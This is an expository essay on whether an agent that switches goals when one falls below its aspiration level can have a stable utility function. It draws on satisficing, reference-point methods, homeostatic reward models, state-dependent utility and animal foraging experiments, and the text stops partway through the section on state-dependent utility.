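# Whether an agent that switches goals when one falls below its aspiration can have a stable utility function

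## What goal switching is, and what a stable utility function would be

In goal switching, an agent with several goals works on one at a time, and switches when the current goal reaches its target level or another falls below its own. Researchers have described this mostly in firms. For example, a manufacturer with angry customers focuses on deliveries. Once the complaints die down, it turns back to costs, and deliveries may start to slip again.

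In the usual economic model, by contrast, a decision-maker ranks all possible outcomes once and chooses the highest-ranked one within reach. If an agent's ranking really changes whenever its attention does, the agent might trade in circles, pay for each trade, and fall behind competitors that keep to one ranking. Whether goal switching has these consequences depends on details of the switching rule that the original accounts left vague.

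### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (a 1953 memorandum, followed by a 1955 article of the same title), the economist Herbert Simon set out to define rational choice for organisms with little computing ability. Economists readily count an animal's top speed as a constraint on what it can do, and Simon proposed to count limits on calculation and prediction in the same way.

Simon's main simplification was to sort payoffs into a few categories. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, any higher price as very satisfactory and any lower one as unsatisfactory. Simon justified ignoring the difference between $16,000 and $25,000 by pointing out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller therefore needs an acceptance price. In psychological terms, that price is an aspiration level,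 the level at or above which the agent counts a goal as satisfied. Chess players similarly look for a good move instead of the best one, and a player who finds a forced mate seldom searches for another. Simon worked through two combinations about eight moves long and found that a complete analysis of each required only about 100 lines of play.

This is called satisficing, which means looking for a course of action that is good enough. With one goal and a fixed aspiration level, it is compatible with utility theory. If every price at or above the seller's aspiration level has a utility of 1 and every lower price has a utility of 0, a seller who takes the first acceptable offer maximises utility. This function makes the seller indifferent between $16,000 and $25,000, which is strange but consistent.

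Choosing is harder when an agent has several goals. A person choosing between two jobs may care about salary, climate and how pleasant the work is, and have no common scale for comparing them. Simon saw the same structure in group decisions, where each member has their own payoff, and in decisions under uncertainty, where each possible consequence has its own payoff. In all these cases, he wrote, the maximising model breaks down "for lack of a complete ordering of the payoffs". He proposed instead setting an aspiration level kᵢ for each goal i and accepting an option only if its payoff Vᵢ is at least kᵢ on every goal. Many options or none may pass this test.

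Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, think that later writers have undervalued this part of the theory. Satisficing in Simon's sense means meeting several separate constraints, and a surplus on one cannot make up for a deficit on another. They place at the opposite extreme a decision-maker who scores each action's effect on every goal, adds up the scores and acts on the total.

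### One goal at a time

Simon's test applies to all the goals together. In Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the firm attends to one goal and then the next. They saw a firm as a coalition of people whose demands conflict, with goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit that nobody has fully reconciled. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, retells Cyert and March's example of a firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy its customers. The firm can deal with the conflict by attending to smooth production first and to the customers afterwards.

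Cyert and March called this outcome quasi-resolution of conflict, because the firm carries on while the conflict remains. They wrote that its procedures "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension". *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organisations, quotes that remark and explains that people start working on a goal when performance falls below the aspiration level. Once performance rises above that level, they move on to the next goal that needs action.

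Goals are kept separate partly because a firm is divided into departments. The firm splits a large problem into smaller ones and lets each department solve its own according to its own goal, which Cyert and March called local rationality. As Hu (2012) explains in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, the sales department looks mainly at sales and the production department at production, while those who set prices look to profit. Each department's decision only has to be acceptable by its own standard, so the firm needs spare resources, or slack, to absorb inconsistencies between departments. Such a department could have an ordinary ranking of outcomes, but it is unclear whether the firm as a whole, or a manager responsible for several goals, has one.

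One reason to run an organisation this way is that weighing goals against each other takes thought and starts quarrels. Another comes from computer simulations by Ethiraj and Levinthal. Simulated organisations given many weakly correlated goals at once stopped changing what they did, because the actors could not find changes that improved performance on all of them. Concentrating on a single goal, and varying that goal over time, was one of the strategies that got the organisations to start changing again.

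Decision-makers also update their aspiration levels based on their own past results and those of their peers, according to *Structuring the situation* (2023), an article on goals in the tradition of Simon, Cyert and March. When performance is below the level, they search for different ways of working. They start close to the problem and to current practice, and stop at the first alternative that looks likely to bring performance back above the level.

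### Preference and utility

The notation x ≽ y means that the agent regards outcome x as at least as good as outcome y. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, the agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them.

A preference is complete when the agent can compare any two outcomes:

for all x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

It is transitive when the comparisons fit together along a chain:

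if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

A utility function u represents the preference when it gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes and equal numbers to outcomes between which the agent is indifferent:

u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if x ≽ y.

With a finite number of outcomes, an agent has such a utility function if its preferences are complete and transitive. The utility of each outcome can be the number of outcomes it is at least as good as. With infinitely many outcomes, a further condition is necessary, which matters when an agent ranks its goals in strict order. In either case, an agent with incomplete or circular preferences has no such function, because numbers can always be compared and their order is never circular. For example, if the agent strictly prefers A to B and also B to A, u(A) would have to be both larger and smaller than u(B).

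An agent can have a stable utility function u without calculating it or knowing about it. Cyert and March observed that firms never reduce their goals to a common dimension. This describes how firms decide, and such a function could still fit the resulting choices.

A stable utility function has to satisfy one more demand, which concerns time. If ≽ₜ is the agent's preference at time t, then a single u must do for every t:

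u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if x ≽ₜ y, at all times t.

Jonaityte and Warglien write that if attention to goals is limited, shifts in attention will affect preference orderings. Taken literally, that rules out a stable utility function. But an agent can change which goal it is working on without changing its preferences. For example, someone who puts down bread to reach for water can still value both as they did before.

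### Two bundles

In a simplified numerical example, Cyert and March's firm has two goals, customer service (C) and production smoothness (S). It measures each in points and has an aspiration level of 10 for both. A goal's shortfall is how far it is below its aspiration level, or zero if the goal is satisfied. The firm can choose between two bundles of outcomes.

| | Customer service (C) | Production smoothness (S) | Shortfall |
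|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle A | 12 | 8 | 2, in S |
| Bundle B | 8 | 12 | 2, in C |

Suppose the firm holds A. Smoothness is at 8, which is below 10, so it becomes the attended goal, the one the firm works on and uses to judge its options. A trader offers B in exchange for A, and the firm accepts because B scores 12 on smoothness. Customer service is now at 8, so it becomes the attended goal. The trader offers A back, and the firm accepts because A scores 12 on customer service. After two swaps, the firm holds A again. This is an exchange cycle, and a trader who could charge a fee for each swap would have a money pump. A firm that was indifferent between A and B might also make both swaps, but it would not pay for them.

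Suppose another firm holds A and attends to smoothness, but nobody offers it anything. Its managers work on the production schedule until S rises from 8 to 10, while C stays at 12. Both goals are then satisfied, so the managers stop. Like the first firm, this one attends to the goal that is below aspiration, but it hasn't gone through a cycle, and nobody has learned whether it prefers A or B.

### What the rule leaves open

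The rule does not specify which goal the firm should choose when several are unmet. Only one goal is short in A and B, but suppose the firm has C 7 and S 9. *Content and process* gives two answers: attention goes to the most pressing gap, or decision-makers take the goals in some order of priority. If the largest gap is the most pressing, the firm should turn to customer service, which is 3 points short. If smoothness has priority, it should turn to smoothness, which is 1 point short. The firm might also stay with whatever goal it was already pursuing until that goal reaches 10, in which case the answer depends on its history. The most-pressing-gap rule treats a point of service as comparable with a point of smoothness, but Simon's reason for separate aspiration levels was that such comparisons are often unavailable.

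Hu, who studied fuel efficiency, safety and reliability in American cars, points out that an agent with two goals turns to the other one when the first is met. For agents with three or more goals, Hu found no theoretical rule or empirical research establishing which goal comes next. The order may also differ between firms, because it depends on what each firm's dominant coalition wants.

The rule may direct only the agent's effort, as in the firm that worked on its schedule, or it may also decide which offers the agent accepts. In *Structuring the situation*, performance below the aspiration level triggers search, and the same comparison can also be used to judge whether an alternative is good enough to adopt. That does not settle which goals the alternative has to satisfy. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) requires an alternative to reach the threshold on every relevant criterion.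 A firm that applied this test to the two bundles would refuse to swap A for B, because B has only 8 points of customer service, and would refuse the reverse swap, because A has only 8 points of smoothness. The exchange cycle appears only if the firm judges offers solely by the goal it is attending to.

The rule "attend to the goal below aspiration" also doesn't specify how far the agent may let its other goals fall. Smoothing production may worsen customer service. If each one-point gain in S lowers C by one point, a firm that starts from A reaches 10 on both goals and meets both targets. If each gain lowers C by two points, the firm reaches its target for S, but C falls to 8, below its own target. A more careful firm following the same rule would stop halfway, at C 10 and S 9, because it had set a floor under customer service, a level below which it will not let that goal fall while it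 works on another.

An agent's aspiration levels may stay fixed or change. Simon supposed that they rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find, which in the long run tends to ensure that some satisfactory option exists. He also allowed for a more persistent agent that keeps its aspiration levels and widens its search.

Changes in aspiration levels can affect how a firm ranks the two bundles. Suppose each level moves halfway towards the latest result in every period. After two periods with A, the firm's level for customer service has risen from 10 to 11.5 and its level for smoothness has fallen from 10 to 8.5. Against these levels, A is short by half a point and B by 3.5. An identical firm that spent the same two periods with B has the opposite levels, so for it B is short by half a point and A by 3.5. If the two firms judge bundles by their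 shortfalls, they now rank A and B in opposite ways, although they started with the same goals, aspirations and rule. Comparison with peers could have a similar effect. A firm whose rivals all manage 7 points of smoothness may come to regard 8 as enough and stop attending to smoothness.

An agent that switches goals can be described in four competing ways. It may be reducing its shortfalls all along, so that one fixed utility function fits its choices. It may have a state-dependent utility function, whose value depends on both the outcome and the condition of the agent or the world. It may have a lexicographic ordering, which compares options on the first goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. Or it may have no fixed preference ordering.

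## First view: the agent is reducing its shortfalls, so one fixed utility function fits

A firm that switches between improving customer service and smoothing production may want the same thing throughout. Suppose it always wants to reduce its worst shortfall. It should then switch goals whenever a different goal has the worst shortfall, but its ranking of outcomes stays the same. Several fixed utility functions produce this switching, and some also explain why the firm stops when it meets its targets.

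### The worst shortfall

Write xᵢ for the level of goal i and kᵢ for its aspiration level. The worst-shortfall function scores an outcome by the goal that is furthest below its aspiration level:

W(x) = minᵢ (xᵢ − kᵢ).

The firm with C 7 and S 9 has gaps of −3 and −1, so it scores −3. Another point of service would raise the score to −2, while another point of smoothness wouldn't change it. Only improving the worst goal can raise the score, so a firm that maximises W works on that goal. If a machine then breaks down and smoothness drops to 5, smoothness becomes the worst goal and the firm switches to it. The economist Roy Radner, who studied how this rule affects a firm's survival, called it putting out fires.

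W keeps rising above the aspiration levels. At C 12 and S 10 the score is 0, and a maximiser of W would keep improving smoothness, but the managers in the earlier example stopped there. Capping W at 0 fits their behaviour and leaves the function just as stable. Every outcome that meets both targets then scores 0, so further work gains the managers nothing.

The switching tends towards balance. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, proved that if an efficient outcome has equal gaps on all goals, maximising the worst gap selects it. An outcome is efficient if no goal can improve without another getting worse. A firm that can divide 18 points between service and smoothness would end at 9 and 9.

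When the two gaps are tied, a firm that looks only one step ahead can get stuck. At C 9 and S 9, one more point on either goal leaves the worst gap at −1, so the firm has no reason to add it, although adding one point to each would meet both targets.

### The boss and the staff

A fuller version of this function comes from work on software that helps people plan. In *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, Wierzbicki (1980) imagined an organisation with a boss and a staff. The boss sets an aspiration level for each goal. The staff work out which levels are attainable and propose detailed plans, and the boss either accepts a plan or changes the levels and asks again.

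Wierzbicki assumed that boss and staff agree on what counts as an improvement in each goal, though they may weigh the goals differently. The staff propose only efficient plans. If the aspiration levels are out of reach, the staff come as close as they can. If the levels are attainable with nothing to spare, the staff must propose a plan that matches them exactly. If there is a surplus, the staff may divide it according to their own preferences. Wierzbicki acknowledged that this is an ideal, since real staff bargain with their bosses, who can be inconsistent.

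He then asked what function such a staff would be maximising, and called it an achievement function. It has two main properties:

- Order preservation: an outcome that is better on the goals gets a higher score. In the strong form, improving one goal is enough if no other gets worse. In the weaker form, all the goals have to improve.
- Order representation: the outcomes that score zero or more are exactly those that reach every aspiration level. Order approximation relaxes this slightly, so that a few outcomes just outside that set may also score zero or more.

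No function can have both strong order preservation and exact order representation. W has exact representation but only the weaker form of preservation, which is why it stalls at C 9 and S 9. One of Wierzbicki's 1980 example functions takes the smaller of the sum of all the gaps and the worst gap multiplied by a constant. If the constant is larger than the number of goals, the score depends only on the worst gap while any goal is unmet, so the stall remains.

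A later version, which Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, treats as the prototype, removes the stall by adding a small multiple ε of the sum:

σ(x) = minᵢ (xᵢ − kᵢ) + ε Σᵢ (xᵢ − kᵢ).

With ε = 0.1, the firm at C 9 and S 9 scores −1.2. Raising service to 10 brings the score to −1.1, so the first step is now worth taking.

The added sum lets a surplus offset a shortfall, which satisficing in Simon's sense forbids. Wierzbicki gives the limit on the rate of exchange as 1 + 1/ε, or 11 points of surplus for 1 point of shortfall when ε is 0.1. A firm with C 32 and S 8 is 22 points over on service and 2 points short on smoothness, and it scores 0, the same as a firm with 10 on both. A smaller ε raises this limit but keeps it finite. Ogryczak points out that letting ε shrink to zero turns the rule into a lexicographic one, which uses the sum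 only to break ties between the worst gaps and can no longer be read directly as a utility.

The sum can also distort choices when one goal can't be improved. Ogryczak's *Reference Point Method with Lexicographic Min-Ordering of Individual Achievements* gives an example with six goals, rescaled so that 1 means a goal has reached its aspiration level. One plan scores 1.0 on each of the first five goals. A rival plan scores 1.2 on four of them and 0.3 on the fifth. If only these five goals counted, the first plan would win because its worst score is higher. But the sixth goal scores 0.3 under either plan, so their worst scores are tied and the choice depends on the totals. The rival wins by 5.4 to 5.3 because its surpluses on four goals outweigh a shortfall that could have been fixed. Ogryczak's remedy is to compare the second-worst scores when the worst are tied, then the third-worst, and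 so on.

### Squared shortfalls

A smoother function avoids this reversal without a chain of tie-breaks. Square each goal's shortfall and add up the squares:

L(x) = Σᵢ max(kᵢ − xᵢ, 0)².

The agent prefers outcomes with a lower L, so its utility function is −L. In Ogryczak's example, the first plan has one shortfall of 0.7 and a loss of 0.49. The second plan has two shortfalls of 0.7 and a loss of 0.98. The agent prefers the first plan with or without the sixth goal, because that goal's shortfall can't be changed and adds the same amount to both losses.

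Although L counts every shortfall, a firm that minimizes it works on the largest first. Because L squares each shortfall, a small improvement in a goal reduces L at a rate of twice that goal's shortfall. When C = 7 and S = 9, the rate is 6 for service and 2 for smoothness. Raising service by a whole point reduces L from 10 to 5, while raising smoothness by a whole point reduces it only to 9. The firm therefore works on service until the two shortfalls are equal and then divides its effort between them. Once both goals are satisfied, both rates are zero and the firm stops.

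This argument assumes that an hour's work adds as many points to one goal as to the other. Suppose the firm's service score (C) is 7 and its smoothness score (S) is 8, and an hour's work adds either 0.1 points to service or 0.2 to smoothness. An hour spent on service reduces L by 0.59, and an hour spent on smoothness reduces it by 0.76. A firm that minimises L therefore starts with smoothness, the smaller gap, whereas a firm that follows the worst-shortfall function starts with service. Cases where the larger gap is also slower to close could therefore help show which function fits a firm.

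The two functions can also rank outcomes differently. An outcome with C 7.5 and S 7.5 has a smaller worst gap than one with C 7 and S 10, but a larger squared loss (12.5 rather than 9). Two firms might therefore switch goals in the same way for months and then choose differently between these two outcomes, each in line with its own unchanging utility function.

### Hunger and thirst

Animals also divide their time between needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a function for the whole set. An animal's internal state H has one number hᵢ for each variable that its body regulates, such as temperature or glucose, and each variable has an ideal value hᵢ*, its setpoint. The animal's drive measures how far it is from all its setpoints together:

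D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The numbers n and m determine how strongly large deviations count. Keramati and Gutkin found that the function matches several known features of animal behaviour if n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it brings about:

r = D(before) − D(after).

With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 2 units short of food but has enough water reduces its drive from 4 to 1 by eating one unit, a reward of 3. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, the same meal brings a reward of only about 0.8, while a unit of water brings about 4.2. The animal should drink first, then eat once its thirst falls below its hunger. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppresses another in this way: hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

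The reward for a given meal thus depends on the animal's condition, but the ranking of internal states does not. A state with lower drive is always better. Adding up the rewards along a path shows why this matters for exchange cycles:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

The intermediate terms cancel, so any loop that returns the animal to its starting state gives a total reward of zero.

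Keramati and Gutkin argue, however, that an animal that added up rewards in this way would be in danger. It would see no difference between a safe path and a path that took it to the edge of death, provided that both ended in the same place. Their remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. If γ is the weight on a reward one step later and is below 1, the discounted total over an unlimited future is

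D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

D₀ is already fixed, so maximising discounted reward is the same as keeping the discounted sum of future drives as low as possible. The rewards around a loop no longer sum exactly to zero. With γ = 0.9, an animal whose drive falls from 4 to 1 and then returns to 4 collects 3 − 2.7 = 0.3. If the drive first rises to 7 and then returns to 4, the total is −0.3. The difference reflects a real benefit, since the first animal spent time in a better state.

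An animal that looks ahead may also act before it has any shortfall. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a cue each day and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, but a rule that waits for a goal to fall below its level would not produce this behaviour. Goal switching therefore matches a maximiser's behaviour only when the maximiser can't foresee the next shortfall or can't do anything about it yet.

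Unlike the shortfall functions, the drive function penalises excess. An animal that is too hot is as badly off as one that is equally too cold, whereas having happier customers than planned is rarely a problem for a firm. Rewards also cancel only if they come entirely from changes in drive. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus T for very tasty food, which the agent receives even when it is full. The agent could then eat, burn off the food and return to its starting state, gaining T each time. Its utility function would have to count the pleasure of eating as well as the state of the body.

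### Uncertain targets

In all these functions, the aspiration level is a known number. But an agent may be unsure what level is good enough, as a business often is about what its customers will accept. In *Expected Utility Without Utility*, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) showed that an agent who maximises the chance of meeting an uncertain target is maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

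The derivation is short. Let X be the uncertain result of an action and T the uncertain target, and assume that X and T are independent, so that learning one gives no information about the other. Define U(x) as the probability that T is at or below x. If the result turns out to be x, the agent meets the target with probability U(x). Averaging over the possible results gives

P(X ≥ T) = Σₓ P(X = x) · P(T ≤ x) = Σₓ P(X = x) · U(x),

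and the right-hand side is the expected value of U. The argument also works in reverse. Any utility function that is bounded, increasing and continuous can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it then has the form of a probability distribution for some target.

Simon's house seller had a sharp acceptance price of $15,000 and was therefore indifferent between $16,000 and $25,000. Suppose instead that the seller thinks the price they need is equally likely to be $15,000 or $20,000. An offer of $16,000 then has a utility of 0.5 and an offer of $25,000 has a utility of 1. The seller now prefers $25,000, even though they still care only about whether the price is enough.

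Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to agents who form their own probabilities, using the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms. They concluded that if an agent obeys these axioms, nobody can tell from its choices whether it is maximising expected utility or its chance of meeting a target. The equivalence is therefore no evidence that firms or people use uncertain targets to make decisions. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offered three interpretations of the target and wrote that none seemed completely convincing.

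With several goals, Bordley and LiCalzi consider an agent that succeeds only if it meets every target. If the targets are independent, the utility of an outcome is the product of the separate chances:

U(x) = U₁(x₁) · U₂(x₂) · … · Uₙ(xₙ).

Maximizing this product also directs effort to the weakest goal, at least when the uncertainty about each target is similar. Suppose the firm thinks each of its two targets is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 15. At C 7 and S 9, its chances of meeting them are 0.2 and 0.4, so it meets both with probability 0.08. Another point of service raises that probability to 0.12, while another point of smoothness raises it only to 0.10. If the firm were certain that both targets were 10, its chance of meeting both would be zero before and after either improvement, so the product would not favor either one.

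### What the firm does with the two bundles

In the original example, bundle A had C = 12 and S = 8, and bundle B had C = 8 and S = 12. The table gives scores for both bundles and for an outcome that exactly meets both aspiration levels. It uses ε = 0.1, the drive function (with n = 4, m = 2 and setpoints of 10), and targets anywhere between 5 and 15.

| | Bundle A | Bundle B | C 10, S 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
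| Worst gap (higher is better) | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Worst gap plus 0.1 × sum of gaps (higher is better) | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls (lower is better) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Drive (lower is better) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Chance of meeting both targets (higher is better) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A and B tie in every row. A firm with any of these functions attends to smoothness when it holds A and to service when it holds B, but it has no reason to pay for a swap in either direction. The tie comes from the symmetry of the example. If the firm gave service more weight, it might prefer A and pay once to exchange B for it, but it would then refuse to go back. No firm with a fixed utility function would pay at every step of a cycle, because its utility would have to rise with each swap and still end where it started.

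The fee has to affect the function's value. Suppose a trader offers B for A and takes a tenth of a point of smoothness as the fee, leaving the firm with C 8 and S 11.9. The worst gap is still −2 and the sum of squares is still 4, so a firm with either function is indifferent and might give away the surplus, which it doesn't value. With Wierzbicki's added sum, the score falls from −2 to −2.01, so the firm refuses.

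### When the fit fails

Which shortfall is largest depends on the units in which the agent measures its goals. If the firm with C 7 and S 8 measured smoothness in half-points, its shortfalls would be 3 and 4 instead of 3 and 2, and it would work on smoothness instead of service. Wierzbicki's later method rescales each goal to a common range before comparing them, but someone still has to choose the range. An observer might infer a firm's exchange rate between goals from what it works on, provided that it always turns to the largest shortfall. A firm that takes its goals in a fixed order, or finishes whatever it has started, may work on a smaller shortfall first, and then these functions do not explain its choice of work.

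Each function also stays fixed only while the aspiration levels do. In Wierzbicki's example, the boss can lead the staff to any efficient outcome by changing only the aspiration levels. Some changes in the levels are harmless. Bordley and LiCalzi show that if a target moves only part of the way towards the result the agent is judging, the result meets the new target exactly when it would have met the old one. But if the target depends on circumstances, as when an investor needs a higher return because inflation is high, a single utility function of the return alone is no longer enough.

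The most important condition for all these functions is that the agent considers every goal when it judges an offer, even though it lets its worst goal direct its work. The firm that traded A for B and back again judged each offer only by the goal it was attending to, so no fixed function of C and S fits its choices.

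## Second view: the agent's utility depends on the state it is in

The firm that traded bundle A for bundle B and back again seemed to want different things at different times. Economists can describe such an agent with a stable utility function by letting utility depend on both the outcome and the state, which is the condition in which the agent receives the outcome. The agent's preference between the bundles can then change with its state while the function stays the same.

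### Water and money

Suppose a walker values a bottle of water and a five-dollar note as follows.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 10 | 1 |
| Five dollars | 4 | 4 |

The walker takes the water when thirsty and the money otherwise. No utility function of the item alone fits both choices, but a function u(x, s) of the item x and the state s does. When the walker drinks, they move from the first column of the table to the second, and no number in the table changes.

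Economists mostly use such functions for choices that an agent makes before knowing which state will occur. In Savage's theory, the agent ranks acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state, as an insurance policy pays out if there is a fire and pays nothing otherwise. *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) gives Savage's value for an act f as

Σₛ π(s) · u(f(s)),

where π(s) is the probability that the agent gives to state s. Taste and belief are separate here, because u depends only on the outcome. The state-dependent version replaces u(f(s)) with u(f(s), s). Insurance is a typical reason for the change, since money may be worth more or less to people when they are ill. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) calls it implausible to assume in that setting that utility is independent of the state.

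### Comparing one state with another

If the walker always knows whether they are thirsty, their choices show only the order within each column. Adding 100 to both numbers in the thirsty column wouldn't change any of their choices, so an observer can't tell whether the walker is better off thirsty with water or not thirsty with five dollars.

Choices made in advance reveal more, but they don't show whether the walker expects to be thirsty or merely values water very highly when thirsty. Suppose the walker must decide what to carry and gives thirst a probability of 0.5. Water is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and the money is worth 4. A second observer might suppose that the walker gives thirst a probability of only 0.2, and multiply the thirsty column by 2.5 and the other column by 0.625. Water is still worth 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 5.5, and the money is still worth 4. The two descriptions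 agree on the value of every possible act. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the general result that an observer can pair any probability between 0 and 1 with a suitably rescaled utility function.

Several economists have looked for further evidence that would separate the agent's beliefs from its utilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, added preferences under hypothetical probabilities, such as what the walker would carry if thirst were nearly certain. Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, used changes in an agent's preferences when it learns which states are likely. Jacques Drèze used moral hazard, where the agent can influence which state occurs. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) explains that once an observer knows the agent's beliefs, it becomes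 meaningful to say that a dollar is worth twice as much to the agent in one state as in another.

Drèze's case is closest to goal switching because a firm that works on a goal changes its own state. If the managers spend money to prevent a shortfall in service, the amount suggests how much they mind being short. Managers who always wait for the shortfall provide no such evidence, so their choices may fit a state-dependent utility function without showing which state they prefer.

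### Hungry starlings

Biologists have used state-dependence to explain choices that look irrational. Bateson (2002) reported that the few tests of rationality in animals had all found evidence of irrational behaviour. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that many of the animals had been in different states when they chose. They compared this to a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. The diner's preferences are not circular, because the diner is in a different state at each choice.

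Animal experiments are prone to the problem because animals, unlike people, can't be told what the options are and have to try them repeatedly. In foraging experiments they eat as they learn, so animals that train on different sets of options may reach the test with different energy reserves.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this on European starlings, which pecked coloured keys for food. The birds' main choice was between a large, slow reward and a small, quick one. A third option, the decoy, gave less food per second of delay than either. The last column includes the 60-second pause after each reward.

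| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 5 | 10 s | 4.3 |
| Quick reward | 2 | 4 s | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.9 |

A bird that takes the slow decoy gets four times as much food per minute as one that takes the small decoy. A decoy could therefore affect later choices by changing how hungry the bird is, even if the bird never compares it with the other options.

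In one experiment, ten starlings chose between the large reward and the quick one without any decoy. The researchers gave them free food that matched what they would have eaten from one decoy or the other. The birds preferred the large reward more strongly when they had received less free food (p < 0.008), so a change of state was enough to shift their choices.

Another experiment used real decoys and two groups of six birds. One group received extra food that made its total intake the same with either decoy, and the other did not. In the group without extra food, preference for the large reward tended to be stronger with the small decoy (p = 0.06). These birds also broke two standard rules of consistent choice when the researchers compared sessions with different decoys. For example, they chose the quick reward more often when a third option was present, although adding an option should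 never make an existing one more popular. In the group with equal intake, the researchers found no difference in preference (p = 0.68) and no violations.

An experiment with only six birds could miss a real effect of the decoys. The result without decoys is stronger evidence, but even there hunger changed only how strongly the birds preferred the large reward. On average, they preferred it in both conditions.

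Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain the change by supposing that each extra unit of food adds less to fitness as reserves grow. If fitness were the square root of reserves, a bird with 4 units would reach a fitness of 3 by eating 5 more units and about 2.45 by eating 2, a difference of 0.55. For a bird with 20 units, the difference would be only 0.31. The hungrier bird loses more fitness by choosing the smaller reward, so it should make that mistake less often.

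Schuck-Paim and colleagues think that hunger may also explain an earlier experiment by Waite on grey jays, which store food. One group repeatedly chose between one raisin and three, and collected about 62 raisins. The other group chose between two single raisins and collected 25. When both groups then chose between one raisin close to the mouth of a tube and three deeper inside, the second group was more willing to go deep. Waite had attributed this to a bias in how the birds compared options, but the second group also had less food in store. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that differences in state explain every inconsistency in animal choice.

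In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, hunger fully reversed lizards' preference for a constant food supply over a variable one. Well-fed lizards chose the constant supply 9.9 times on average and the variable one 7.3 times. Lizards that had gone 48 hours without food chose the variable supply 10 times and the constant one 7.5 times. The experimenters controlled hunger directly, so they did not have to infer the lizards' state from their choices.

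### Circular choices that maximise survival

An animal's choices can depend on its prospects as much as on its hunger. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that a strategy that maximises fitness can produce intransitive choices. In their model, the available options affect what the decision-maker expects of the future even when it doesn't currently choose them, since an option may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

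An invented example shows how this can happen. A bird needs two units of food within two days. Each day it can visit one of three feeding places, and it rests once it has enough. Only two of the places are open, the same two on both days.

- The field supplies two units, but there is a 10% chance that a hawk kills the bird.
- The hedge supplies one unit, with the same 10% risk.
- The garden has no hawks, but it supplies two units only half the time and nothing otherwise.

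If the field and the hedge are open, the bird should go to the field. It survives with probability 0.9, compared with 0.81 if it starts at the hedge and has to go out again.

If the hedge and the garden are open, the bird should go to the hedge on both days, which again gives 0.81. Starting in the garden gives only 0.75. If it finds nothing there on the first day, it has to try the garden again, because the hedge can't supply two units on the second day.

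If the field and the garden are both open, the agent should start in the garden. Half the time it finds enough food there at no risk, and otherwise it can still go to the field. Its chance of survival is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, compared with 0.9 if it goes to the field first.

The bird chooses the field over the hedge, the hedge over the garden, and the garden over the field. It is equally hungry at the start of each case, so hunger can't explain the cycle. The cycle disappears once the description of each option includes the fallback. The garden is worth 0.95 with the field as a fallback, but 0.75 with the hedge as a fallback. Discussing a 2014 paper by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, the forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* likewise argues that preferring one option to another when more of the second is likely to be available later doesn't imply preferring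 the first in all circumstances.

### States set by the world and states produced by choice

*Trust your gut*, a model of foraging, gives an animal two kinds of state. One is whether food is plentiful or scarce, which the animal can't control. The other is the animal's reserves, which depend on how it has foraged. In a firm, the season and demand are states of the first kind, and the current level of customer service is of the second kind.

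A toy manufacturer might care mainly about customer service (C) in December and smooth production (S) in spring. It prefers bundle A (C 12, S 8) in December and bundle B (C 8, S 12) in spring. If it pays a small fee for each swap, it ends the year with its original bundle and has paid two fees, but it had 12 points instead of 8 on the goal that mattered most in each season. A utility function that depends on both the bundle and the season fits these choices. A trader can't speed up the cycle, because the manufacturer won't pay for another swap until the season changes.

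The firm in the original example changes its own state every time it trades, because the bundle it holds determines its attended goal. The utility of the next bundle y depends on the state, and the state depends on the present bundle x:

v(x, y) = u(y, s(x)).

The function v therefore ranks pairs of a present position and a next position. If the firm judges a bundle by its points on the goal it is attending to, v has four values.

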